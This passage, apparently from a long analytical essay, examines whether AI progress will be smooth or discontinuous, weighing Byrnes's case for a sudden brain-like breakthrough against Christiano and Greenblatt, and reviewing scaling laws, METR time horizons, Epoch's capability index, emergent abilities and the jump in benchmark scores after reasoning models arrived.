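Byrnes has a more specific reason to expect a break. He thinks language models get almost all of their power from imitating human text. A pretrained model tends to say what people often say in the same context. Byrnes thinks people learn very differently. Someone who hears a remark she doesn't understand will usually ask what it means instead of repeating it whenever the subject comes up. Deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language created one, and Byrnes is confident that a language model whose training text contained no grammatical language would never do the same.

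On this account, imitation makes progress smoother because a model quickly acquires rough versions of many human abilities, which developers can then improve. A system that learned as a brain does would have to learn them from scratch. For a long time it would be far worse than existing language models, and few people would notice it or pay for it. Byrnes thinks that by the time it could do something language models could not, it would already have nearly everything it needed to far surpass people. He expects at most two years between such a system seeming irrelevant and becoming superintelligent, and possibly no gap at all if a single training run took it from one to the other.

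Christiano's argument that weak early versions of a new method attract money has a problem, because a weak version has to compete with what customers already have. The better language models become, the better a rival must be before anyone wants it. The first version that sells might therefore be very strong. Investors could still notice the method earlier if they judged it by how fast it was improving, or if it was much better than language models at one narrow task.

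Byrnes's account fits pretrained models better than reasoning models. He wrote that imitation is naturally limited to existing human knowledge. But reasoning models are also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct answer whether or not anyone has written it down, so human knowledge is not an obvious limit on problems whose answers a computer can check.

### What would slow a breakthrough down

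Byrnes argues that a takeoff can be slow only if some specific obstacle keeps it slow. Once developers had a working brain-like system, they could give it more neurons, run it faster, make many copies and combine what the copies learned. Christiano could reply that developers would use these advantages early to make up for a poor algorithm, so few would be left by the time the system reached human level. Byrnes accepts that this could be true of any one advantage, but not of all of them at once. The obstacle would have to let the system do impressive things yet hold it back from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one that would. If researchers did get stuck, he adds, they could look for the brain's remaining tricks in about 100,000 neuroscience papers.

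Greenblatt's candidate is efficiency. He suggests that the first system of this kind to match top human experts might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime. Developers could run it on their largest clusters but would need time to reduce its computation. A thousandfold reduction is about ten halvings, which would take more than a decade at the rate Christiano cited for image recognition. Greenblatt's own forecast for takeoff is much shorter, but he does not expect the whole reduction to come from one insight.

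Byrnes compares his new system to AlphaZero, a game-playing program. He says it took a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, and very little more to get it far beyond that. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled player to well above the best one would take 30 to 300 times as much computation. How long that increase would take depends on how much computation the system uses at the start. If it runs on one graphics card, as Byrnes expects, a large company could find another 299 in an afternoon. If it already fills the biggest data centre in the world, building even thirty times that capacity would take years. Much of the disagreement about speed is therefore about how much computation human-level AI will need at first.

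Another reply to Byrnes is that evolution keeps small changes that help straight away, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many improvements that were each useful when they appeared. People who copy it piece by piece might therefore expect each piece to help. However, they may copy the pieces in a different order from the one in which they evolved. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of simpler working engines, but someone who copies a modern one part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. One of the improvements could also be worth far more than all the others.

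Greenblatt thinks developers could smooth the transition by training a brain-like system on human text as well, since people would probably perform better if they too could absorb that much data. Byrnes replies that a habit of copying would interfere with understanding. He also expects that any system that includes this kind of imitation would be no better than a language model, and probably worse, so it would not fill the gap he is worried about. Neither could test this, because in 2025 nobody had built the kind of system Byrnes has in mind. In any case, a first version can be weak compared with later ones and still be very powerful, as were the first atomic bombs, which destroyed two cities.

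Besides suitcase wheels, Byrnes's exceptions to the rule that profitable fields rarely see such breakthroughs are Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Only the last is much like what he expects from AI. He also mentions causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, where researchers stayed confused for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. This shows that a simple idea can be hard to find, but the framework didn't bring enormous abilities as soon as they found it.

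Computing power that companies have already built could make progress after a late breakthrough steeper. Suppose the largest training runs grow fourfold every year, and researchers discover a new method on a cluster a thousandth of the size of the biggest one. If the method keeps improving with scale, moving it to the biggest cluster would give them about five years' worth of growth at once. The same chips could also run many copies of the resulting system. Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level systems. But plentiful computing power may also let researchers get a new method working sooner, while it is still inefficient.

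### Expecting a new paradigm without expecting a jump

Someone can doubt that language models will reach human level and still expect smooth progress. Byrnes expects a jump because he also believes the new method will be nearly complete before it impresses anyone and will need little computation. Several of the best-known researchers who want a new paradigm do not seem to share these beliefs.

LeCun said in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that he expected gradual progress toward human-level AI over at least a decade, as researchers worked out how to build systems that learn from video, remember, reason and plan. He did not expect it to arrive as an event, with somebody discovering the secret and switching on a machine.

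David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, expect AI to learn mainly from its own experience instead of from human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that this will take AI beyond human abilities. But they point out that an AI learning from the physical world has to wait for the results of its actions. A new drug still needs trials, however quickly an AI designs it. They suggest that this could act as a natural brake on self-improvement, which is the kind of obstacle Byrnes could not find. The brake would be much weaker in mathematics and programming, where an AI can often check its work within seconds.

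Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds a view closer to Byrnes's. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that AI was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research, and that existing models generalised far worse than people. He thought a system that could learn as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away, and that rapid economic growth was likely once such systems were widely used. But he pictured something like a very bright teenager, which would still have to learn each job by doing it, and he had come to see more value in releasing powerful AI gradually so that people could see what it could do.

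## How smooth progress was from GPT-2 to the first reasoning models

Christiano and his critics mostly agree that progress under scaled pretraining was smooth, but disagree about what that implies. The period runs from February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, to September 2024, when it released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Three measurements cover all or part of it: models' error in predicting text, METR's time horizon, and an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Prediction error fell very smoothly, while the other two were bumpier than their trend lines make them look.

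### Prediction error

Developers track pretraining with a number called the *loss*. For each fragment of text, they take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that fragment coming next, and the loss is the average of these values. A model that typically gives the right continuation a 5% chance has a loss of about 3, and one that gives it a 22% chance has a loss of about 1.5.

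In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss fell as a power law in the computation used for training:

loss = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05

Here C is the computation and C₀ is a constant. The formula assumes that developers divide the computation sensibly between a larger network and more text. To halve the loss, they need 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much computation. A tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 11%. Some of the study's trends held over more than seven powers of ten.

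DeepMind researchers refined the formula in 2022. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so the loss has a floor, and only the part above the floor shrinks as a power law. Their figures imply that halving this part takes about 90 times as much computation.

This is the best evidence that pretraining itself is smooth, because it compares models that differ in little except scale. But it relates loss to computation rather than time, and loss doesn't directly measure the abilities people want from a language model.

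### The time horizon

METR's measure is closer to what users care about. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, explain how METR builds it. The test has 170 tasks. In 66 of them, a software developer takes a single step lasting 1 to 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password. Another 97 take a person between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems of about eight hours each. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful human times. METR ran every model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve:

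chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

In this formula, t is the length of the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, so h, the time horizon, is the task length at which the model has an even chance of success.

GPT-2's horizon was 2 seconds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, reached 18 minutes, the longest before the reasoning models. That is about nine doublings in 64 months, or one every seven months, which agrees with the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues fitted to all their data up to early 2025. Their line explains at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The fit is looser than that figure suggests, because when a quantity doubles more than eleven times, a model can be several months ahead of or behind the line without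 lowering the figure much.

The evidence for the early part of the trend is weak. Only three of the models date from before 2023, and METR had to test substitutes for two of them because OpenAI no longer offered the originals. GPT-2 could not take in enough text to attempt the longer tasks, so METR gave it zero on them, and GPT-3 also scored zero. The first few years of the trend therefore depend on the 66 short tasks, which METR wrote much later to extend it backwards. Its staff wrote them without seeing how any model performed, which removes one source of bias. But some are multiple-choice questions, and the formula does not account for lucky guesses. METR also fitted a trend to the longer tasks alone, using only models from 2023 onward, and extended it back to 2019. That trend had a doubling time of 172 days, which is within the margin of error.

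The choice of tasks matters too. Kwa and colleagues repeated the exercise with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from public software projects. For the last four models they compared before the reasoning models, the two sets of tasks give quite different histories:

| Model | Release | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (first version) | November 2023 | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
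| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18.2 minutes | 5.9 minutes |

On METR's tasks, the horizon barely moved for six months and then doubled in five weeks. On SWE-bench Verified, it grew fivefold with GPT-4o and then stopped growing. Some of this unevenness comes from error in the human times. The SWE-bench times are estimates rather than timings of actual attempts, and four problems from the easiest group, which METR counted as about 4 minutes each, took its contractors 33 minutes on average. Even so, both sets consist largely of programming, and the sudden improvement came with a different model on each.

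Averaging hides other jumps. GPT-3.5 already succeeded on 95% of METR's shortest tasks, so GPT-4 added only three percentage points there, but on the main set of longer tasks it raised the success rate from 1% to 23%. A single number can also hide how uneven a model's abilities are. METR later reported that on tasks of around two hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

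### Epoch's capability index

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because early models score almost nothing on it and later ones get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join many benchmarks into one long scale. They assume that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α depends on how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. A computer then finds the values that best reproduce 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The formula contains no dates and no figures for computation, so a steady rise over time is a finding and not an assumption. The published index stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

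Epoch AI estimates that scores on its index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024, but warns that estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain. The data in its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) begin in March 2022 with a single result for GPT-3.5, so they cover less than half of the period and can't be used to determine whether GPT-3 was a jump.

In the period the index does cover, the scores look more like a series of jumps than a steady rise. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, while a version of GPT-3.5 from that June scored 113.0. If the GPT-3.5 of March 2022 was about equally good, GPT-4 brought a gain of 13 points in a year. At 8 points a year, that is 20 months of progress, so AI Impacts' rule gives a jump of about eight months. Progress then slowed to about 3 points a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 led the index for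 roughly a year, longer than any model since. Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024 with 126.5, and by June the record was 130.

The exact size of the step is uncertain, since Epoch's 90% range for GPT-4 is 121 to 130. But a graph of record-setting models makes the period look smoother than it was, because it has no points during the flat year.

The index also rests on the assumption that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. They find that Claude models do better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. If models suddenly improve on one benchmark out of 38, the calculation treats most of the change as a peculiarity of that benchmark.

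### Abilities that appeared suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They found many tasks on which scores stayed at chance while training computation grew by several powers of ten, then rose quickly. One was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Models trained with up to about 10^22 operations scored no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better.

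Arithmetic was another example. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes. The second largest got two-digit addition right about half the time and three-digit addition less than 10% of the time. The largest, 13 times the size, got two-digit addition right almost every time and three-digit addition about 80% of the time.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that the choice of measure often creates the jump. Suppose a correct answer takes ten steps and a single mistake spoils it. If the model gets each step right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. As p rises from 50% to 70%, the score goes from 0.1% to 3%, which looks like no progress, but as p rises from 70% to 90%, the score goes from 3% to 35%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. They also found that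 over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tasks came from two measures, neither of which gave partial credit.

Later work supported part of this reply. As Ho and colleagues note, David Owen found in 2024 that training computation predicts benchmark scores moderately well, and Schaeffer and others found that the strength of this relationship depends on the measure. They found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict largely because a model can give steadily more probability to the right option and still fail if it prefers a wrong one. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that jumps fade when researchers first train every model on material resembling the test, which suggests that some small models had the knowledge but were unused to the format. But Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that on some tests models stayed at chance until their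 loss fell below a certain value, even with measures that gave partial credit.

How performance is measured explains many of the jumps, but probably not all. This explanation also matters less than it may seem for people who use AI or worry about it. A program that is 90% correct may not run, and someone who wants a working program cares about the score on the whole task.

The word "sudden" is also misleading because these graphs plot ability against computation, not time. According to Kwa and colleagues, the computation used to train leading models grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and early 2025, or about 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, an ability that emerges over a tenfold increase in computation takes about a year and a half to emerge. It seems sudden when one developer makes the whole tenfold increase between two models.

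### Whether GPT-3 was a discontinuity

GPT-3 came out 15 months after GPT-2 and was more than 100 times as large. Barnett and Branwen's dispute over perplexity was about this model. Perplexity is the loss in another form. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. On the Penn Treebank, an old collection of newspaper text, GPT-2 scored 35.8 and GPT-3 scored 20.5, which Barnett considered close to the trend. Branwen conceded that OpenAI might have been two years early, but asked who had predicted that a model of GPT-3's size would learn new tasks from a few examples in its instructions.

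Barnett replied that nobody on either side had made such predictions, so their absence did not count against Christiano in particular. He also found it a bit suspicious that everything measurable was on trend, while the ability that had supposedly jumped was so hard to measure. Another participant answered that arithmetic is easy to measure, and that GPT-3 had gone halfway up the curve in a single step. This participant also took the lack of predictions as evidence that probably nobody could predict a model's abilities from its size, since anyone with such a valuable skill would have used it.

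In 2021, Yudkowsky asked Christiano how he would measure progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether any such measure would capture the change in kind that many people said they had felt. Christiano suggested looking at some practical use of the two models, and added that OpenAI had spent 100 times as much on GPT-3, so a lot of progress was to be expected. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 had very few uses because it was not quite complete, like a car that can drive itself in 99% of situations and is therefore almost worthless. Christiano thought the main problem was that it was still "really dumb".

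Observers never agreed on how to measure progress. Kwa and colleagues later proposed a measure that places GPT-3 near a straight line, but at that end of the line it is based on tasks that take a person a few seconds. It doesn't measure what people felt when they first used the model.

### What people predicted in advance

Progress can look smooth in hindsight even if nobody could have predicted its path. METR first published its trend in 2025 and Epoch's index is about as recent, so forecasters had neither during the period the two measures cover.

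In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a prize contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best score models would reach on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but the actual figure was 50.3%. They had expected models to pass 50% in 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was surprisingly fast. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was about 68%. The forecasters had considered scores this high very unlikely on both benchmarks.

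The forecasters somewhat underestimated progress in recognising actions in videos and somewhat overestimated progress in classifying images altered to fool the model.

Nearly all of the gain on MATH came from one system, Google's Minerva, which appeared on the day the forecasts closed. Google made it by training an existing language model further on a large amount of mathematical and scientific text. Progress on this benchmark jumped about three years ahead of the forecasts, which would have looked far more accurate a day earlier. But MATH was fairly new and few people had been working on it, and Christiano expects jumps under those conditions. Scores on an earlier language benchmark, LAMBADA, had risen from 7% to 49% within a year of its release.

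Some forecasters learned quickly. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own predictions for the following June, and both results were well within his range. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well, but the contest forecasters again badly underestimated MMLU scores. In a separate tournament that summer, forecasters with excellent records in other fields initially gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, even though Minerva had already reached 50%. By 2025 forecasting had improved. In a survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate.

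Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a selection of programming problems, using models trained with up to a thousandth of the computation, though it reported that some abilities remained hard to predict. These predictions were a success for extrapolation, which OpenAI achieved by holding the training method fixed.

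### How much of the smoothness was spending

The power law describes what a developer gets for a given amount of computation. Steady improvement over time also requires computation to grow steadily, which it did during this period, mostly because companies kept increasing their budgets. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the leading models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

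Progress was uneven when spending was uneven. If computation grows 4.6-fold a year, a hundredfold increase should take three years. OpenAI went from GPT-2 to GPT-3 in 15 months, almost two years ahead of that schedule, much as Branwen had allowed. The same smooth law would have produced a far larger jump if a government had decided in 2019 to spend a billion dollars on one model.

Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods and data. Their results can be used to estimate how much of the rise in the index came from computation. Converted to the published scale, they imply that ten times as much computation adds about 9 points. Growth of 4.6-fold a year would therefore add about 6 points a year, roughly three quarters of the 8 points a year that Epoch measured before April 2024. Better methods and data would account for the rest. This split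 is rough, because when Ho and colleagues directly estimated how much models improve each year at fixed computation, their range was equivalent to about 2 to 12 points.

A successor could benefit from the same steady growth in computation, as Greenblatt expects, but turn it into ability at a different rate. If doubling the successor's computation helped as much as a tenfold increase helps pretraining, the same growth in computation would raise the index more than three times as fast.

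## What happened to the trends when reinforcement learning was added

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which it had trained with reinforcement learning. Other developers soon copied the method and also used it to train *agents*, which carry out long tasks by writing and running code or operating other software. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining, although more pretraining still helps. Reinforcement learning therefore added a new main source of capability, and its addition is the closest test since GPT-2 of how a change of paradigm affects the trends.

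Progress on the broad measures became roughly twice as fast. The initial jump equaled less than a year of earlier progress, though models went from near failure to near mastery on some individual benchmarks within months.

### Epoch's capability index

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two connected straight lines to the record scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The lines meet on 8 April 2024, rising 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. Two lines beat a single line in about 80% or 90% of 2,000 resamplings of the data, depending on how heavily the extra complexity was penalised.

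Ho and colleagues found almost the same break with an earlier version of the index. They also tested their method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, and it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time. A break in a single index is therefore fairly weak evidence that progress sped up.

April 2024 is also an odd date for the break, because it is five months before o1. Epoch's 90% range ends in August 2024, which is also before any reasoning model was on sale. The method may partly explain this, because two lines that have to meet cannot represent a sudden jump. If scores jumped in September, the best fit would start the steeper line earlier.

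Progress may have picked up before o1. The best non-reasoning score in Epoch AI's current data was flat for a year after GPT-4, then rose 11 points in twelve months. The later reasoning models improved only about 1.3 times as fast as that. Epoch's figure for non-reasoning models is lower because it averages the two years.

In April 2026 Epoch AI ran a better test, fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted the next six months. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions for the capability index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't show whether progress changed pace in one month or gradually.

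A fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to write working code for unusual machine-learning problems, without outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the trend. But the three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

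In Epoch's newest figures, from September 2026, scores rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the two fitted lines were 4.7 points apart, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

AI Impacts' rule gives a similar result for the model itself. o1-mini scored 6.6 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had set the record less than three months earlier. That is a jump of about ten months, compared with about eight for GPT-4, which involved no new paradigm. The old method might also have reached o1-mini's score of 136.6, since Epoch's 90% range for the next record-setting non-reasoning model extended to 137.8. The full version of o1 scored 142.7 that December, well above the range.

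By June 2026, the steeper slope had added nearly three times as many points as the initial jump between the trend lines. The best model was then two to three years ahead of the old trend, depending on the estimate of the old rate, although no single model had jumped nearly that far.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, set the last record in Epoch's data, scoring half a point above the reasoning line. No model beat it in the next twelve weeks, but that is only weak evidence of slowing, since o1 held the record for fifteen weeks.

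### METR's time horizon

METR's measure showed no jump at first. In Epoch AI's copy of the data, o1-preview has a time horizon of 22 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 18 minutes in June, and a doubling every seven months would have put the best model at 24 minutes by September, when o1-preview was released.

The gap opened over the next few models. The full o1 reached 39 minutes in December 2024, when the old trend implied 33. In April 2025, o3 reached 91 minutes, or around 110 by Kwa and colleagues' figure, when the trend implied 48. That put o3 six to eight months ahead of the trend.

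Estimates of the new doubling time vary with the tasks and models included. Epoch AI found that growth became 40% faster in October 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a doubling time of about four months. *METR time horizons now 10x year* gives about three and a half months, based on METR's revised estimates, which include longer tasks. Over a year, the horizon would grow 8-fold at the four-month rate and nearly 11-fold at the faster one.

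The latest part of this trend is the least certain. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that even the enlarged set of tasks is nearly too easy for the best models. Globaia, an educational organisation, puts the longest horizon in April 2026 at roughly 17 hours, slightly above the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably.

Even so, if Globaia's figure is roughly right, by April models had nearly reached the level that the long-run trend implied for the end of 2026. At the start of that year, the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours, meaning it could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person that long. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by December. The forecaster's guess at the time, which allowed for faster growth, was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than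 about 15.

### What reasoning training was worth

In 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated that, on benchmarks that reward reasoning, reasoning training helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, or about a year and a half of growth at the usual rate.

The effect on the whole index was smaller. Ten times as much computation adds about 9 points, so the 4.7-point gap between Epoch's lines corresponds to a little over three times as much computation. A smaller effect makes sense because the index includes many tasks on which reasoning helps less.

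Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow a more direct comparison, since they were built on the same pretrained network. Epoch AI scores the ordinary version, DeepSeek-V3, at 133.1 and the reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, released less than a month later, at 139.7. The difference equals about a year of progress at the old rate, and it probably understates the gain because DeepSeek had already used an early reasoning model to help train V3.

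DeepSeek later said that the reasoning training had cost about $294,000, compared with more than $5 million for V3. That was a year of progress for about a twentieth of the cost, the kind of cheap gain that Christiano expects when few people have worked on a method. But Google's early attempt, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, scored only about one point more than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash, so developers still had to learn how to do this training well.

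### The benchmarks that jumped

Scores on individual benchmarks changed far more abruptly than the index. The most famous case is ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. In each puzzle, the solver has to work out a hidden rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. That December, a version of o3 that OpenAI had not yet released scored 87.5%.

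Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI published in November 2024, made a similar leap. At release, the best models solved less than 2% of the problems. A month later, OpenAI reported 25% for o3.

| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, May 2024) | 87.5% (o3 before release, December 2024) | 7 months |
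| FrontierMath | under 2% (November 2024) | 25% (o3 before release, December 2024) | 1 month |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) | 18 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1% (March 2026) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | 8 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | no earlier score | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) | – |

The two leaps of December 2024 came partly from how OpenAI ran the tests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC benchmarks, reported that the 87.5% run used 172 times as much computation as another run that scored 75.7%. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on most of the public practice puzzles. The ordinary version, released the following April, scored about 53%.

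The low starting score is also misleading, because it came from GPT-4o answering each puzzle directly. In June 2024 Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and kept the ones that fitted the examples, which scored 43%. In a contest that year, systems built for the puzzles improved from 33% to 55.5% on a separate hidden set.

Among ordinary models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14% in June 2024, o1-preview 18% in September, o1 about 32% in December and o3 53% the following April. Scores rose quickly, but without a single enormous jump.

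The FrontierMath results are similar. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it, and no model reached 25% in Epoch's tests until GPT-5 in August 2025. In its own test, OpenAI had probably given o3 much more computation, and it may have used a different selection of problems. The ability was real, but models that customers could afford gained it over nine months instead of one.

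Chollet and colleagues made ARC-AGI-2 harder for reasoning models, and o3 scored only 3%. Scores then rose in several large steps, to about 16% with Grok 4 in July 2025, about 54% with GPT-5.2 Pro that December, and nearly the maximum with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while AI models scored under 1%. In the November results reported by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. Astra also scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so that result is not comparable with the March score. The comparable scores rose from under 1% to 79% in eight months, but two dates are too few to tell whether the rise was steady or came mostly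 from one model.

### How steps can add up to a steady rise

Suppose an index averages 40 benchmarks, and every month models go from 0% to 100% on one more of them. The score on each benchmark jumps all at once, but the index rises by a steady 2.5 points a month.

The score on a single benchmark can also jump while the underlying ability improves steadily. Under the formula Epoch uses, how suddenly the score rises depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a steadily improving model quickly goes from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them. For example, if each point on the index multiplies a model's odds of solving a question by 2.7, a model improving by 14 points a year goes from 5% to 87.5% in about four months. If the questions vary more, so that each point multiplies the odds by only 1.2, the same rise takes almost two years.

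Benchmark designers make jumps even more common, because they want tests that current models fail and replace a test once models have mastered it. Scores on almost any successful benchmark will therefore start near zero and rise quickly, whether or not AI in general has made a sudden advance.

This choice of tests is also a problem for the index. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. The size of a point depends on the formula's assumptions. People also choose benchmarks in response to what models can do, and the essay gives this as a reason to be wary of the 2024 acceleration. If developers and test designers both turned to mathematics and code that year, some of the faster rise could be a change of focus. This is unlikely to explain all of it, since METR found similar exponential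 growth in other fields, starting from different levels.

Even when average progress is smooth, a jump in one ability can matter a great deal. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

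There is no sign of a comparable jump in general capability. Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that Anthropic released two months after Mythos Preview, was almost exactly on the trend line of Epoch AI's index. Even if Mythos Preview was already as capable in April, it was only about two months ahead of the trend. A seven-month lead is far too small to count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standards, but it was enough to make Anthropic hold back its best product, and it would have left defenders with seven months less than they expected to repair software.

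### The two-curve model

The faster trend may not last. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's steady exponential could be two technologies, each of which grows quickly and then levels off. Their formula is:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base capability and reasoning each follow an S-shaped curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. For a model without reasoning, the second term in the brackets is zero. Because the formula multiplies base capability and reasoning, reasoning can keep the total growing quickly after base capability has slowed. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints keeps growing until the last midpoint and then flattens.

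Ge and colleagues fitted the formula to METR's 15 record-setting models up to November 2025. In their fit, base capability passed its midpoint in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its midpoint in June 2026. The resulting curve stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026, then levels off unless another breakthrough arrives. They offer this as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast. Their model has more parameters than METR's, and they could test it only on the data they had used to fit it.

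METR objects that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Ge and colleagues' results illustrate this. They also fitted a single S-curve to the same models, and its midpoint was in June 2025, a year before the midpoint for reasoning.

The single S-curve had its midpoint in mid-2025, when the best horizons were a little under two hours. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at its midpoint, so the ceiling should have been three or four hours. But METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours in December 2025, two months before the paper appeared.

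The two-curve version is harder to test. METR's long-run trend implied a horizon of roughly ten hours by July 2026, and the two-curve model predicts a ceiling not much more than double that. The April estimate of 17 hours was already well above the curve, but METR's tasks are too short to show whether growth then stopped.

Other evidence suggests that progress did not plateau. Most of the progress on ARC-AGI-3 may have come after July. In November METR, with access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed the speedup mostly to AI helping with the research.

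The idea behind the model holds even if its dates are wrong. A long smooth trend can consist of several methods that each stop producing gains. If it does, the past record is some evidence that new methods arrive in time and extend the trend without a large jump, but the trend will continue only if people keep finding them.

### How predictable reinforcement learning is

When OpenAI announced o1, it published graphs in which the model's score on a mathematics contest rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation used, both for reinforcement learning and for answering. But a couple of graphs from one company are weak evidence compared with the scaling laws for pretraining.

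Devvrit Khatri and colleagues made a much larger study in 2025, using more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. They found that a model's success rate during reinforcement learning follows an S-curve:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling, C is the computation so far, M is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model has 50% of the possible gain when C equals M, 75% at 3M, and 90% at 9M.

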